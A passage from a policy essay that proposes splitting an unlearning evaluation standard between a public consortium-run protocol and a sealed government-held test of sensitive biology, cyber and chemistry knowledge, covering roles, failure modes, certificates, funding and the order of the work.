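| Publish corpora, code and versions | MLCommons or a university consortium | Outsiders can find mistakes |
| Write the hidden questions | SecureBio for biology, other specialists for cybersecurity and chemistry | They know the subjects |
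| Hold the questions and run the sealed test | The UK institute or CAISI | Security, and no commercial stake |
| Hear appeals and retire tests | A small board with cleared members and nobody who enters methods | It has no reason to defend an old test |

The public protocol would produce the rankings and report full tradeoff curves. The sealed test would check whether the best public results hold for sensitive knowledge. If they don't, the organisers should say so and repair the proxy, because the method may have done exactly what its forget corpus specified.

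This is the best of the three designs, mainly because it limits secrecy to the few questions that need it. A failure in one part would also do less damage than in the other designs. If the government withdrew, the public half would continue, and if the public test became stale, the hidden questions could reveal it.

Dividing the work between a consortium and a government laboratory takes more coordination than the other options. The two halves could become inconsistent, for instance if the laboratory kept running an old version of the evaluation program after the consortium had changed the prompts. A single version number for both halves would help, as would having the laboratory rescore a few reference models, some of them unlearned, after every change. Companies might also advertise a pass on the sealed test as proof that a model is safe, so the certificate should name the test, its date,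 the attacks it included and the margin of error.

Nobody has promised to pay for a shared standard. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence. If governments adopt the proposal, a shared test of open models would be a small addition.

The order of the work matters more than who hosts the standard. Researchers could first agree on the public protocol and run it for a year, while the UK institute or CAISI tried a small sealed test on the same models. If the results matched, the EU AI Office could accept them as evidence under its code, and ISO/IEC or IEEE could turn the protocol into a formal standard. Starting with the formal standard would fix the corpora and the floors before anyone had tested whether they work.
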